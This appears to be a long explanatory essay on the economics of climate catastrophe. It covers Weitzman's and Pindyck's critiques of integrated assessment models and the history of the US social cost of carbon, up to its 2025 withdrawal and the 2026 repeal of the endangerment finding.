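In older versions of DICE, γ is 2, and a well-known model of climate feedbacks by Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker gives a g of 2. With these values, the result is finite only if η is below 1.5. With Weitzman's steeper damage function, η has to be below 1.15. The calculation assumes the final temperature arrives on a fixed date, which exaggerates the tail, but it shows that adding a policy does not by itself solve the problem.

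A government may also be able to wait, learn how sensitive the climate is and then change course. Weitzman agreed that this would be a good answer if the damage could be undone quickly. But he cited calculations that if emissions stopped completely after carbon dioxide had reached 800 parts per million, the level would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before the Industrial Revolution. By the time a disaster was visible, it might be too late to prevent it, except perhaps by reflecting sunlight away from the planet, which has serious dangers.

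Weitzman's last argument was about what to do when experts disagree. If a policy maker thinks the fat-tailed and thin-tailed models are equally likely to be right, the policy should lean towards the fat-tailed one, because wrongly ignoring it would do much more harm than wrongly following it. He compares the policy maker to a homeowner who gets conflicting advice about fire insurance and would be foolish to decide by tossing a coin. The reasoning resembles his argument for averaging present values when the discount rate is uncertain. This reasoning works when the possible loss is large but limited. If the loss has no limit, any model that predicts one will dominate the decision, however little anyone believes it, and the asteroid problem returns.

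### Rival catastrophes

Climate change is one of several candidates for an unlimited loss. In 2009 Weitzman listed "biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets, pandemics, runaway computer systems, and nuclear proliferation". (Strangelets are hypothetical particles that some people feared might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets.) In 2011 he changed the wording to "runaway rogue computers". Nordhaus, whose own list included "robotic enslavement", argued that anyone who accepted the theorem would be overwhelmed by anxiety about so many infinitely bad outcomes. Weitzman called this "guilt by association" and replied that other dangers are no reason to ignore climate change.

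Weitzman also gave reasons for ranking climate change above asteroids and genetically modified crops as a risk, though he admitted that they might be little more than intuition. Astronomers have good data on asteroids, so the risk is well known and tiny. By his rough figures, a climate cataclysm in the next two centuries is thousands of times more likely than a collision with a very large asteroid. For modified crops, he relied on general knowledge that natural selection has already tested countless combinations of genes, so an artificial plant is unlikely to outcompete wild ones. In his model, asteroids have a high n (data) and modified crops a high k (prior knowledge), whereas both are low for the climate. He made no such case about runaway computers, which in 2009 had no track record and no obvious natural limit, so their n and k would also have been low.

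Weitzman's reply also does not address the problem of facing several potential catastrophes. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that preventing all of them may not be worthwhile, even if preventing each one alone would pass a cost-benefit test. Paying to prevent one makes people poorer, so paying to prevent the next is a greater sacrifice.

Weitzman's model with a floor illustrates this. Suppose two independent threats each have a 0.5 percent chance of ending civilisation, and removing either would cost 75 percent of consumption. With λ at 1,000 and η at 2, utility is 1,001 − 1/C for survivors, where C is the fraction of consumption that remains, and zero if civilisation ends. Removing one threat is then worth 83 percent of consumption when it is the only one, which is more than the 75 percent cost, so each passes the test.

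| Threats removed | Consumption left | Chance of survival | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.0% | 990 |
| One | 25% | 99.5% | 992 |
| Both | 6.25% | 100% | 985 |

The best policy is to remove one threat and accept the other. Removing both is worse than doing nothing. If the threats differed in cost or probability, a government would need the figures for both to choose between them, so a model of climate change alone would not be enough.

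## Is a flawed model better than no model?

A government that can't afford to prevent every catastrophe needs figures for each one, and Pindyck doubts that an IAM can supply them for climate change. He called the models close to useless in 2013. In a second paper, published in its final form in 2017, he argued that they were worse than useless because they can lead officials to believe that economists know things they don't.

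His first complaint is that a modeller can get almost any result, probably by changing only the discount rate.

Complexity makes a model's result look more authoritative than it is. An official who can't easily judge the equations that turn assumptions into a dollar figure takes the figure for science because a computer produced it. This is less true of DICE than of some other IAMs. DICE is small and public, and Pindyck could print its damage function on one line and explain what was wrong with it.

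He also objects that the models are no help in assessing catastrophes. Unless the discount rate is very low, he argues, the most likely amounts of warming do too little damage in present value to matter much. The case for strict policy therefore rests on the chance of a catastrophe, for which the damage functions have no evidence behind them. His argument was truer of the models he examined than of DICE-2023, which gives an SCC of $87 at a 3 percent rate with only a small allowance for tipping points.

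Pindyck criticises the models harshly but still thinks governments should not wait to act. In 2013 he favoured starting with a carbon tax at roughly the US government's own figure, then $21 or $33 per ton, which politicians could raise or lower as they learned more. That figure came from runs of DICE, PAGE and FUND, which are among the models he criticises.

### Why more random draws do not help

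Modellers usually respond to uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation. Pindyck objects that nobody knows which probability distributions to draw from, or which equations to put the draws into. To test how much the choice of distribution matters, he compared three plausible ones for the rise in temperature: a gamma, a Fréchet and one that Roe and Baker derived from their model of climate feedbacks. He gave all three the same mean and variance, yet they implied that people should pay very different amounts to avoid the warming.

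A simpler version of the test, with only two possible temperatures in each distribution, shows how this can happen. The last two rows give the share of consumption people should give up to avoid all the warming when η is 2.

| | Equal chances of 1.5 °C and 4.5 °C | 90% chance of 2.5 °C, 10% chance of 7.5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean warming | 3 °C | 3 °C |
| Standard deviation | 1.5 °C | 1.5 °C |
| Worth paying, older DICE damage equation | 2.6% | 2.6% |
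| Worth paying, Weitzman's damage equation | 8% | 31% |

The DICE damage equation depends on the square of the temperature, and two distributions with the same mean and variance have the same average square. Someone who used that equation to compare them would conclude that the shape of the distribution doesn't matter. With Weitzman's steeper equation, the 10 percent chance of 7.5 °C accounts for most of the expected damage. So people can't tell from a simulation alone how much its damage equation leaves out.

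Some evidence seems to favour the simulations. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes a comparison of six IAMs by Kenneth Gillingham and others, in which uncertainty about the numbers in the models mattered more for the SCC than differences between the models. But IAMs that produce an SCC tend to be closely related, so comparing them won't expose a mistake they all share. *Integrated assessment of climate change* (Weyant, 2014) cites a review that found 27 studies with independent estimates of the SCC between 1980 and 2012. Nineteen used versions of DICE, PAGE or FUND, and most of the rest simplified or extended one of them.

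Monte Carlo simulation poses a further problem when modellers use it to choose a policy. In the usual method, the computer solves the model afresh for each draw, as if the planner in that run knew the true climate sensitivity. Cai points out that this leaves out any aversion to uncertainty. A planner who doesn't know the climate sensitivity may want a policy that protects against being wrong, and averaging the policies from runs that treat it as known won't provide that protection.

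The remedy is to put the uncertainty inside the model. Cai, Kenneth Judd and Thomas Lontzek did this in DSICE, a version of DICE in which the planner knows that a tipping point may come but not when. The chance of tipping in a given year is

p = 1 − e^(−h × (T − T₀))

when the temperature rise T is above a threshold T₀, and zero below it. If h is 0.003 and the planet stays 1 °C above the threshold, the chance is 0.3 percent a year, or about 26 percent over a century. In a version with five tipping points that affect one another, the initial SCC rose nearly eightfold. An IAM can therefore include catastrophes, contrary to what Pindyck suggests. But the modeller still has to choose h, the threshold and the size of the damage, and the SCC depends on those choices.

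### "Measurement without data"

Pindyck compares the authority of IAMs with that of an earlier set of computer models. In the early 1970s Jay Forrester, and then Donella Meadows and colleagues in *The Limits to Growth*, used simulations to argue that the world would soon run out of oil, copper and other resources, and that rich economies would then shrink dramatically. They urged people to cut their use of resources at once. Pindyck thinks the argument ignored basic economics. As copper becomes scarce its price rises, so people use less of it and look for substitutes. The real prices of most resources fell over the next 40 years. He says the models were little more than the original argument with growth rates attached, but that people trusted them because running them required a computer.

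Nordhaus was one of the economists who had exposed this. In 1973 he published a critique of Forrester's model, subtitled "Measurement Without Data". Forty years later, Pindyck made much the same criticism of the damage function in DICE.

The comparison is not quite fair, and Pindyck says he does not mean to equate the two kinds of model. The "Limits" models left out how people respond to prices, which economists already knew, so a better economist could have improved them. The DICE damage function doesn't contradict any established result, and no economist has the evidence it lacks.

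The episode also supports the view that a flawed model is better than none. Nordhaus could show what the "Limits" models assumed because their equations had been published. If Forrester and Meadows had offered only their expert opinion that resources were running out, critics would have had much less to examine.

### The case for having a number

Metcalf and Stock (2017) argue in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* that an agency comparing the costs and benefits of a rule has to put some value on the harm from carbon dioxide. If the agency decides that the harm is too uncertain to value, the calculation treats it as zero. Rules would then pass only if their other benefits, such as reducing soot or mercury, exceeded their costs. The evidence that climate change has substantial costs is overwhelming, so zero is a worse estimate than almost any the models produce.

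Some economists argue that uncertainty should make a policy maker cautious about acting. Metcalf and Stock trace this idea to William Brainard's 1967 work on monetary policy, but note that the conclusion depends on the model. In later work by Marc Giannoni, uncertainty about which model is right led to a stronger response, to protect against the worst case. Neither result justifies pushing the estimate of harm towards zero.

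They then judge each possible source of a number by whether it would use the best available science, let outsiders understand and reproduce the number, have experts review and update it, guide further research, and withstand lawsuits and political pressure. In their view, letting each agency choose its own number does badly, and an official government model would do better but raise suspicions of political interference. They conclude that the US government's existing process, which used three published IAMs, did reasonably well but needed regular updates and outside review.

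These tests favour computer models, since a model with public code is easy to reproduce even if somebody made up its equations. None of them directly checks whether the number is likely to be right. The "best available science" test comes closest, but the best available science on 5 °C of warming may not be good enough.

Metcalf and Stock's criticism of Pindyck's proposal to rely on expert opinion is partly mistaken. They take him to mean that the experts may not use IAMs, and they doubt that a court would accept such a ban, but he writes that experts may base their opinions on IAMs if they wish. Their other objections are stronger. An outsider can't rerun an expert's judgement, and governments tend to choose panels to represent a range of views rather than for scientific credibility alone.

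In his 2017 survey of the models, Nordhaus defends how he chooses their values, though he does not answer Pindyck by name. IAMs rely on calibration, setting values from outside evidence instead of estimating the whole model statistically. Engineers and climate scientists do the same when a system is too complex to estimate or when no suitable data exist. This is a good defence of the method, but it assumes that outside evidence exists, and there is very little for damage above 3 °C of warming.

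The uses he lists for IAMs are easier to defend than their estimates of the social cost of carbon. The models keep forecasts of output and emissions consistent, and they show how changing one assumption affects the rest of the model. Weyant likewise argues that they have shown which inputs matter most and which policies hold up under a wide range of assumptions, even though their results differ by up to a factor of ten. Pindyck accepts some of this. He says early IAMs helped economists understand how emissions, temperature and output are connected, and he recommends Nordhaus's 2013 book, which uses DICE to teach the subject.

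In his 2017 article, Weyant adds that much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in scientific knowledge, not from how people build the models. Pindyck could agree, because his complaint is that the knowledge is missing.

Cai (2020), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*, quotes the economist Geoffrey Heal's intermediate view that IAMs can show how complex systems behave but are not accurate enough to give numbers, so the case for action has to rest on avoiding a small risk of disaster. Cai objects that a government setting a carbon tax must still choose its size. *Climate Models as Economic Guides*, in Issues in Science and Technology, is more sceptical. It argues that the full uncertainty in the Stern Review is too large to support any conclusion about urgency, and that the same applies to Nordhaus's case for delay. This may be right about the calculations, but a government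 that reaches no conclusion still has a policy, which is to leave emissions unpriced.

The regulator's argument is therefore sound, but it shows only that a government needs some number. Whether that number should come from an IAM depends on how the alternatives perform.

### Pindyck's alternative, worked through

Pindyck compares the problem to assessing the risk of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. No data could show how likely that was, so analysts considered plausible events, and their work still helped governments judge the benefits of arms control. For climate change, he would ask experts how likely various catastrophic losses are and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent them. The SCC is then the present value of the avoided losses divided by the number of tons of emissions cut.

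It doesn't matter in this method whether a loss comes from extreme warming or from extreme damage at moderate warming, so nobody needs to know the climate sensitivity or the damage function. As an example, Pindyck suggests chances of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 of losing 10, 30 and 50 percent of output in 50 years' time. The expected loss is

0.2 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% + 0.05 × 50% = 7.5%

He does not calculate a dollar figure for this example, which would require more assumptions. Suppose world output stays at $100 trillion a year, the loss is permanent once it begins, and preventing it requires avoiding 1 trillion tons of carbon dioxide emissions. The expected loss is then $7.5 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a permanent loss of that size is worth $150 trillion in year 50 and $13 trillion today, or $13 per ton avoided. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with output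 growing by 2 percent a year from today.

| Discount rate | SCC, constant output | SCC, growing output |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $13 | about $60 |
| 3% | $57 | about $470 |
| 2% | $139 | no finite value |

Lowering the discount rate from 5 to 2 percent multiplies the SCC by more than ten when output is constant, a larger increase than in DICE-2023. Pindyck acknowledges that the discount rate still matters and suggests showing results for several rates. But modellers can do that with DICE too, so his method has no advantage on the first flaw he lists in IAMs.

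The SCC also depends on the other inputs. It halves if preventing the losses takes 2,000 billion tons, and it rises by a third if the chance of the worst outcome is 0.1 instead of 0.05. The expected loss leaves out risk aversion. With η at 2, people should be willing to give up 10.3 percent of output to avoid this gamble, more than the expected loss of 7.5 percent.

The method also gives the average benefit per ton of a very large cut in emissions, whereas a regulator considering a rule on refrigerators wants to know the harm from one more ton. The two are equal only if every ton avoided reduces the danger by the same amount. The method also leaves out ordinary damage because it concentrates on catastrophes. Metcalf and Stock consider this a mistake, because ordinary damage from warming is likely to be large, particularly in poor countries.

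The method is clear enough that anyone can check the whole calculation in a few minutes, and someone who thinks 0.05 is too high knows exactly which number to dispute. Showing 0.05 by itself also makes it much harder to pretend that the number is a scientific finding.

### What the experts answered

Pindyck tried out his proposal in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019). He contacted several thousand researchers who had published on climate change, and hundreds replied. He asked how likely it was that climate change would reduce world output by various amounts, including 20 percent or more, and how much emissions would have to fall to avoid an extreme loss.

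The answers implied an average SCC of $200 per ton or more, but they varied greatly between experts. When Pindyck removed the most extreme answers and kept only the experts who were confident in theirs, the average fell to between $80 and $100. Both results were well above the US government's estimate at the time. The choice of which answers to count could halve the SCC, which suggests that the survey had partly shifted the modeller's discretion over inputs to whoever selected the experts.

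Frances Moore and colleagues combined the two approaches in a 2024 article in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They collected 1,823 estimates of the SCC from 147 studies and surveyed the researchers who had produced them. The published estimates for 2020 had a mean of $132 after the team cut off the extremes. The surveyed researchers thought this literature was biased downwards, partly because too few studies had tried different model structures, such as ones in which climate damage persists and slows economic growth.

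Moore's team then trained a machine-learning model to predict the SCC from the features of each study. They used it to estimate what the published values would have been if the studies' mix of assumptions had matched the experts' views. The mean rose to $283, with half of the distribution between $97 and $369.

The survey and the synthesis are not fully independent evidence for an SCC above $200, because both rely on the judgement of people who publish on climate change and read one another's work. Pindyck's figure is also an average over a large cut in emissions, while the estimates that Moore's team collected are for one extra ton. The more useful finding is that experts who know the models well think the models' published results are too low. This makes it harder to argue that replacing IAMs with expert judgement would lower the SCC, but it does little to narrow the range of estimates.

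### Starting from a target

A government can value emissions without estimating the damage they cause. Since 2009 the United Kingdom has based the value on the cost of meeting its climate targets. Officials estimate the cost of each way to cut emissions, then add up the cuts, starting with the cheapest, until they meet the target. The cost of the last ton cut is the carbon price used to judge new policies. In 2021 the government set this price at £241 per ton for 2020, plus or minus 50 percent.

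The method needs no damage function and doesn't count harm in the distant future. It also keeps departments consistent, since a transport project and a heating project that each save a ton of emissions get the same credit. Cai cites an argument by Simon Dietz and Samuel Fankhauser that, once a country has an emissions target, prices of this kind are often more consistent and robust than the social cost of carbon.

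Carbon prices set to meet a temperature limit still depend on a model. In Nordhaus's 2017 results from DICE, holding warming to 2.5 °C required a carbon price of $229 per ton in 2020, compared with $35 on the model's optimal path. He also reported that 2 °C was out of reach without technology to remove carbon dioxide from the air by mid-century. Yet DICE-2023, which he revised with Barrage, gave a 2020 price of only $75 for the stricter 2 °C limit. Forecasts of abatement costs and warming rates can therefore also be wrong by a large factor, although people can correct them sooner because they observe the price of solar panels every year.

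The difficult judgement now lies in choosing the target. Metcalf and Stock raise a related objection to copying other governments' carbon prices, which would be right only if politicians had absorbed the science and ignored pressure from the groups that would bear the costs. A target set by a parliament has the same weakness, but voters can see who chose it and vote them out, which they can't do to the modellers who choose a damage function.

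### Policies that do tolerably well in many models

Another approach is to keep all the plausible models and look for a policy that is not disastrous in any of them. Cai describes two versions for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. Under the max-min method, the policymaker chooses the policy whose worst outcome across the models is the least bad. Under the min-max regret method, the policymaker calculates how far each policy falls short of the best policy in each model, and chooses the one whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest.

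The table shows an invented example with two models, one with mild damage and one with severe damage. Losses include climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions, as a percentage of output.

| Policy | Loss, mild model | Loss, severe model | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| Moderate cuts | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Deep cuts | 6 | 7 | 4 |

Max-min selects deep cuts because their worst result is 7. Min-max regret selects moderate cuts, which are never more than 1 point worse than the best choice. Cai thinks max-min is often too conservative because it is based only on the worst model. He reports that Terrence Iverson applied min-max regret to the 2007 version of DICE, with uncertainty about climate sensitivity, the damage coefficient and the relative weight of growth and the environment. The method can therefore handle disagreements about values as well as facts.

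These methods are a better answer to Pindyck than a Monte Carlo simulation, because they don't require anyone to invent a probability distribution. But suppose someone adds a third model to the example, in which the losses are 90, 60 and 20 percent. The largest regret for moderate cuts jumps from 1 to 40, and min-max regret now recommends deep cuts. It does so however unlikely the third model is, which brings back the problem of Nordhaus's asteroid. Someone still has to judge which models are plausible enough to include, and that judgment largely replaces the missing probabilities.

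## How did the social cost of carbon enter US regulation, and how did it lose its place?

Since 1993 an executive order has required US regulators to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules. For years most regulators left carbon dioxide out of this analysis, which amounted to valuing the harm from emissions at zero. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) did this in 2006 when it set fuel economy standards for light trucks. It argued that published estimates of the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide varied too much for it to choose one.

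Several states and environmental groups sued. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the standards, partly for their "failure to monetize the value of carbon emissions". NHTSA had put dollar values on other uncertain benefits, such as energy security. The judges accepted that nobody knew the right figure for carbon but did not accept zero as a reasonable guess. They left the agency to choose the figure.

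Each agency then chose its own value for a ton of emissions, so the same reduction could count for more under one agency's rules than under another's. The Department of Transportation used $2 a ton for harm inside the United States and $33 for harm worldwide, and the Department of Energy used a range from $0 to $20. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had preliminary estimates of $40 and $68, depending on the discount rate.

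In 2009 the Obama administration brought the agencies together to agree on common values. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) records that they began with five interim values from published studies. The central value, $19, was the midpoint between two averages, $5 at a discount rate of about 5 percent and $33 at about 3 percent.

### How the 2010 group reached $21

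For its main estimate, the group ran DICE, PAGE and FUND itself and gave all three models the same inputs in three areas.

- **Climate sensitivity.** The group used Roe and Baker's distribution, with a median of 3 °C and a two-thirds chance of a value between 2 and 4.5 °C. It cut the distribution off at 10 °C.
- **Growth and emissions.** It took five scenarios from an exercise at Stanford University that compared larger models, including IMAGE and MESSAGE. Four assumed little or no new climate policy, and the fifth assumed that countries would stabilise greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million.
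- **Discounting.** It used constant rates of 2.5, 3 and 5 percent.

Each model first calculated the damage in every year up to 2300. The group then added a small amount of carbon in one year, ran the model again, and discounted the extra damage back to the year of the emission. It did this for all 45 combinations of three models, five scenarios and three discount rates, with 10,000 random draws for each combination. For each discount rate, the group averaged the 150,000 results with equal weight.

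The table shows the averages for a ton emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars. The rows for single models average the group's results over its five scenarios.

| | 5% | 3% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | $9 | $28 | $42 |
| PAGE | $7 | $30 | $49 |
| FUND | –$1 | $6 | $14 |
| All three | $5 | $21 | $35 |

The $21 in the middle column became the government's central value, though it matches none of the individual models' estimates. Two of those estimates were near $30, and the third, from FUND, was $6. Without FUND, the central value would have been $29. FUND's estimates were low because they rested on the assumptions that people become less vulnerable to the climate as they grow richer and that extra carbon dioxide helps crops grow. The group did not try to decide whether those assumptions were right.

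It also considered assigning probabilities to the five scenarios but decided it had too little information. But an average with equal weights treats each scenario as having a one in five chance. Someone who thought worldwide action to stabilise greenhouse gases was very unlikely would have had reason to use different weights, which would have produced a different SCC.

The group left the damage functions unchanged. It called them incomplete and highly uncertain but saw no better option "short of launching our own research program". This mattered most at low discount rates. At a 3 percent discount rate, about 45 percent of the SCC in DICE came from years in which the planet was more than 3 °C warmer, and almost no evidence supported the damage function at those temperatures.

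The group added a fourth official value of $65, the 95th percentile of the results at a 3 percent discount rate, to allow for unexpectedly severe damage. It mentioned Weitzman's dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply, and left their disagreement to further research.

### Why 3 percent, and whose harm?

In a 2003 document called Circular A-4, the White House budget office had told agencies to use a discount rate of 7 percent when a rule displaces private investment and 3 percent when it mainly affects consumption. The three models express climate damage as lost consumption, so the group chose 3 percent. As a check, it calculated the long-run return on US Treasury notes after inflation and tax, which came to 2.7 percent.

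The other two rates also came from markets. The 5 percent rate was the after-tax return on company shares, which had returned about 7 percent before tax. It would be the right rate if climate damage rises and falls with the economy. The 2.5 percent rate allowed for uncertainty about future interest rates. Two statistical models of how rates drift over time, both starting at 3 percent, gave equivalent constant rates of 2.2 and 2.8 percent, and the group averaged them.

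The group also considered ethical arguments like Stern's. It thought they could support rates from about 1.4 to 3.1 percent but found the bottom of that range hard to justify. Its method was therefore closer to Nordhaus's than to Stern's, but its rate, based on safe government debt, was much lower than Nordhaus's 5.5 percent.

The group also chose to count harm worldwide, which affected the SCC as much as the discount rate did. US agencies normally count only effects on people in the United States. The group reasoned that American emissions do damage everywhere, and that the United States could not solve the problem unless other countries also cut their emissions. For agencies that wanted a domestic figure, it suggested 7 to 23 percent of the global one. The low end came from FUND, and the high end was the US share of world output. The group called this range "highly speculative", partly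 because harm abroad could reach the United States through migration or political instability.

### From $26 to $190, by way of $1

The official SCC rises over time because a ton of CO2 does more harm in a hotter and richer world. The table gives each value for a ton emitted in 2020 so that they can be compared fairly.

| Set in | SCC for 2020 | Discount rate | Harm counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $26 (2007 dollars) | 3% | Worldwide |
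| 2013 | $43 (2007 dollars) | 3% | Worldwide |
| 2016 | $42 (2007 dollars) | 3% | Worldwide |
| 2017 | $1 to $7 (2018 dollars) | 7% and 3% | United States |
| 2021 | $51 (2020 dollars) | 3% | Worldwide |
| 2023 | $190 (2020 dollars) | 2% | Worldwide |

The 2013 increase came entirely from new versions of the three models, since the group kept its scenarios and discount rates. The government first used the higher values in a rule on microwave ovens, without asking for public comment on them, and critics in Congress objected. In 2016, the group made small corrections and added values for methane and nitrous oxide.

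In March 2017 President Trump disbanded the group and told agencies to follow Circular A-4. The agencies kept using the same three models, and neither the science nor the global damage the models calculated had changed. Counting only harm inside the United States reduced the SCC from about $50 to about $7, and discounting at 7 percent instead of 3 reduced it further, to about $1.

President Biden re-established the group on his first day in office. A month later it issued an interim SCC of $51, the 2016 figure adjusted for inflation. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group critical of climate regulation, notes that the group's final values were due by January 2022 but had not appeared when EPA published its own at the end of 2023.

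### The redesign

EPA's estimate followed a 2017 plan by a committee of the National Academies of Sciences. The committee recommended that the government stop averaging three complete models and build one from four separate modules: population, growth and emissions; the climate; damage; and discounting. Specialists could then supply each module, and the government could replace a faulty one without discarding the rest. Under the averaging method, when FUND gave $6 and PAGE gave $30, an official could not easily see how much of the gap came from the climate equations and how much from the damage equations.

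The committee also wanted to replace the constant discount rates with one that depends on economic growth, as in the Ramsey rule.

Kevin Rennert and his co-authors built such a model, GIVE, and published it in *Nature* in 2022. Instead of a few fixed scenarios, it draws population, growth and emissions from probability distributions based partly on surveys of experts. They chose a δ of 0.2 percent and an η of 1.24 so that the near-term discount rate would match a market rate of 2 percent. With growth of 1.5 percent a year, for instance, the Ramsey rule gives

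0.2% + 1.24 × 1.5% = 2.1%

These values are close to Stern's, although Rennert and his colleagues derived them from interest rates rather than from an argument about fairness between generations. Long-term interest rates had fallen since the government wrote Circular A-4 in 2003, so using market rates now produced a discount rate that critics had once dismissed as a product of philosophy.

About $90 of GIVE's $185 per ton comes from deaths caused by heat and $84 from farming losses. Energy use accounts for $9 and sea-level rise for $2. The total therefore depends heavily on the value of a statistical life and on crop studies. The model leaves out many other harms.

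*Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (EPA, 2023) accompanied a rule on pollution from oil and gas wells. To reach its $190 figure, EPA averaged results from GIVE's damage functions and two other sets of damage estimates. In EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), the economist Maureen Cropper called the work "a huge advance" and said it met all of the Academies' short-term recommendations. She was well placed to judge, but she had also co-chaired the committee that made those recommendations. Richard Newell, the other co-chair, was one of Rennert's co-authors, an example of how the few experts who can build such a model overlap with those who can check it.

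### How much of the rise came from the discount rate?

Mondaq's *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* attributes the rise from $51 to $190 largely to a lower discount rate and better science, without separating their effects. GIVE's results allow a rough separation of the two. At a near-term discount rate of 3 percent, its SCC is $80.

| | SCC for 2020 | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Interim value, 3% | $51 | – |
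| GIVE, 3% | $80 | × 1.6 |
| GIVE, 2% | $185 | × 2.3 |

The discount rate was therefore the larger cause of the increase. DICE-2023 supports this, since lowering the rate from 3 to 2 percent doubles its SCC. The rate's contribution in dollars depends on the order in which the changes are applied. If the discount rate changes last, as in the table, it accounts for $105 of the $134 increase. If it changes first and has the same proportional effect on the old models, it accounts for about $67, or half.

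The factor of 1.6 combines the effects of the new damage estimates, climate equations, growth projections and form of discounting. The damage estimates alone could have raised the SCC by more than this only if the other changes lowered it. A change of one percentage point in the discount rate still affected the SCC more than ten years of new research on climate impacts did.

### Did the number change any decisions?

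Hahn and Ritz (2015), in *Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?*, tried to determine whether the SCC had changed agencies' decisions or had only been cited to support choices they would have made anyway. They collected every major federal rule that used the SCC between May 2008 and April 2013, which gave them 53 policies with complete estimates of costs and benefits. More than half set energy standards for products such as dishwashers and electric motors.

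They recalculated each policy's net benefit with carbon valued at zero. Fifty policies had a positive net benefit with or without the SCC, and the other three had a negative one either way. EPA had adopted these three rules, which limited hazardous pollution, because the law required it to set standards.

Lower carbon emissions, valued using the SCC, provided 14 percent of the policies' net benefits on average and up to 70 percent in one case. But the policies usually saved people so much on fuel or electricity that their benefits exceeded their costs even without the SCC. This was true even of the three rules on greenhouse gases from vehicles. When Hahn and Ritz made the extreme assumption that fuel savings were worth nothing, including the SCC changed the result in one of seven analyses, the one for cars and light trucks sold from 2017 to 2025.

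The SCC had more influence on decisions about how strict a rule should be. For 43 policies, the agencies had published figures for at least one alternative they rejected. Including carbon changed which option had the highest net benefit for 12 of these policies, and for six of those 12 the agency chose the option that ranked highest with carbon included.

That does not prove that the SCC caused the choice, because agencies often pick an option for other reasons. Hahn and Ritz therefore made a rough estimate. Agencies chose the top-ranked option 58 percent of the time and any other given option about 11 percent of the time, so being ranked first seemed to raise an option's chances by 47 percentage points. The SCC changed the top-ranked option in 28 percent of cases, and

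0.47 × 0.28 = 0.13

This suggests that the SCC affected about one decision in eight. That is probably an overestimate, because it assumes that the ranking determined the agency's choice. An option that saves a lot of electricity may rank first and also appeal to officials for reasons unrelated to the calculation.

The study also ended before the SCC rose. After inflation, EPA's $190 is about six times the 2010 figure for the same year. If carbon made up 14 percent of a policy's benefits, which was the average, this increase would raise its share to about half. A rule that already passes a cost-benefit test would still pass with a higher SCC, but a stricter version could then have larger net benefits. No comparable count exists for the rules that used $190, and most of them did not last long enough to have much effect.

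### What the courts upheld

An SCC that changes few decisions can still matter in court, because judges ask whether an agency has given good reasons for its rule. In *Zero Zone v. Department of Energy* (2016), makers of commercial refrigerators challenged new efficiency standards. They objected that the department had counted climate benefits for the whole world but costs only for the United States. The Seventh Circuit upheld the standards and found it reasonable to count global benefits, since the emissions have global effects.

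A low figure can fail the same test. In 2020 a federal court in California rejected the Interior Department's repeal of limits on methane from oil and gas wells on public land. Among other things, the judge faulted the department for ignoring harm outside the United States, which had made the repeal look much less costly.

Courts defer to agencies on technical questions and ask only whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its choice, so these rulings do not show that $21 or $51 was correct. Republican-led states challenged the $51 figure directly, but in 2022 and 2023 two appeals courts dismissed their suits because the states could not show that the SCC itself had harmed them. Any harm would come from later rules, which the states could challenge once they were issued.

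### The withdrawal

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed *Unleashing American Energy* (Federal Register, 2025). The order disbanded the interagency group again and withdrew its estimates. It called the SCC illogical, politicised, poorly grounded in science and without a basis in legislation, and told EPA to consider removing it from all federal decisions.

Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, sent agencies their instructions on 5 May. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) ends the policy of using one estimate of the social cost of carbon across the government. It instructs agencies to stop considering greenhouse gases unless the law requires it, and to do only the minimum where it does. Even if a court makes an agency count tons of emissions, the agency should not convert them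 into dollars. Clark expected cases that need a dollar figure to be "few to none".

His stated reason is that the uncertainties are too great, so a dollar figure would mislead the public. He lists eight, starting with whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, a question climate scientists settled long ago. Others are real uncertainties, including future economic growth, the link between warming and damage, and the discount rate. In 2010 the interagency group itself listed most of them and concluded that agencies should use a range and keep revising it. Pindyck shares the worry about false precision but still wanted a carbon tax.

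In 2006, NHTSA made much the same argument as Clark, and it lost. In case an appeals court reads a law as requiring a dollar figure, Clark tells agencies to ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", the practice of declining to follow a court's interpretation in other cases. Lisa Friedman reported in the *New York Times* that Michael Greenstone, a Chicago economist who had helped lead the original group, said "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

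The 2025 change went further than the one in 2017. The first Trump administration kept the models and changed two inputs, which anyone could change back. Under Clark's instructions, agencies publish no figure, so critics have no assumptions to correct.

### The endangerment finding

The government then removed the rules that had used the figure. In 2009 EPA had concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and this "endangerment finding" was the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions. On 12 February 2026 EPA repealed the finding and all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles.

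According to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*, the EPA relied mainly on the legal argument that the Clean Air Act does not let it regulate vehicles to address global climate change. On that reading, the size of the SCC is irrelevant, because the EPA can't issue such a rule however large the benefits are.

An obvious obstacle to this argument is *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court held that the Act covers greenhouse gases from new vehicles. EPA says that later Supreme Court decisions on agency powers call for a new reading. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026) argues that this is unpersuasive, since one of those decisions, *Loper Bright*, expressly left earlier interpretations of statutes in place. The criticism is more convincing because the writer shares EPA's view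 of what the Act should mean and once argued for it in a brief to the Court.

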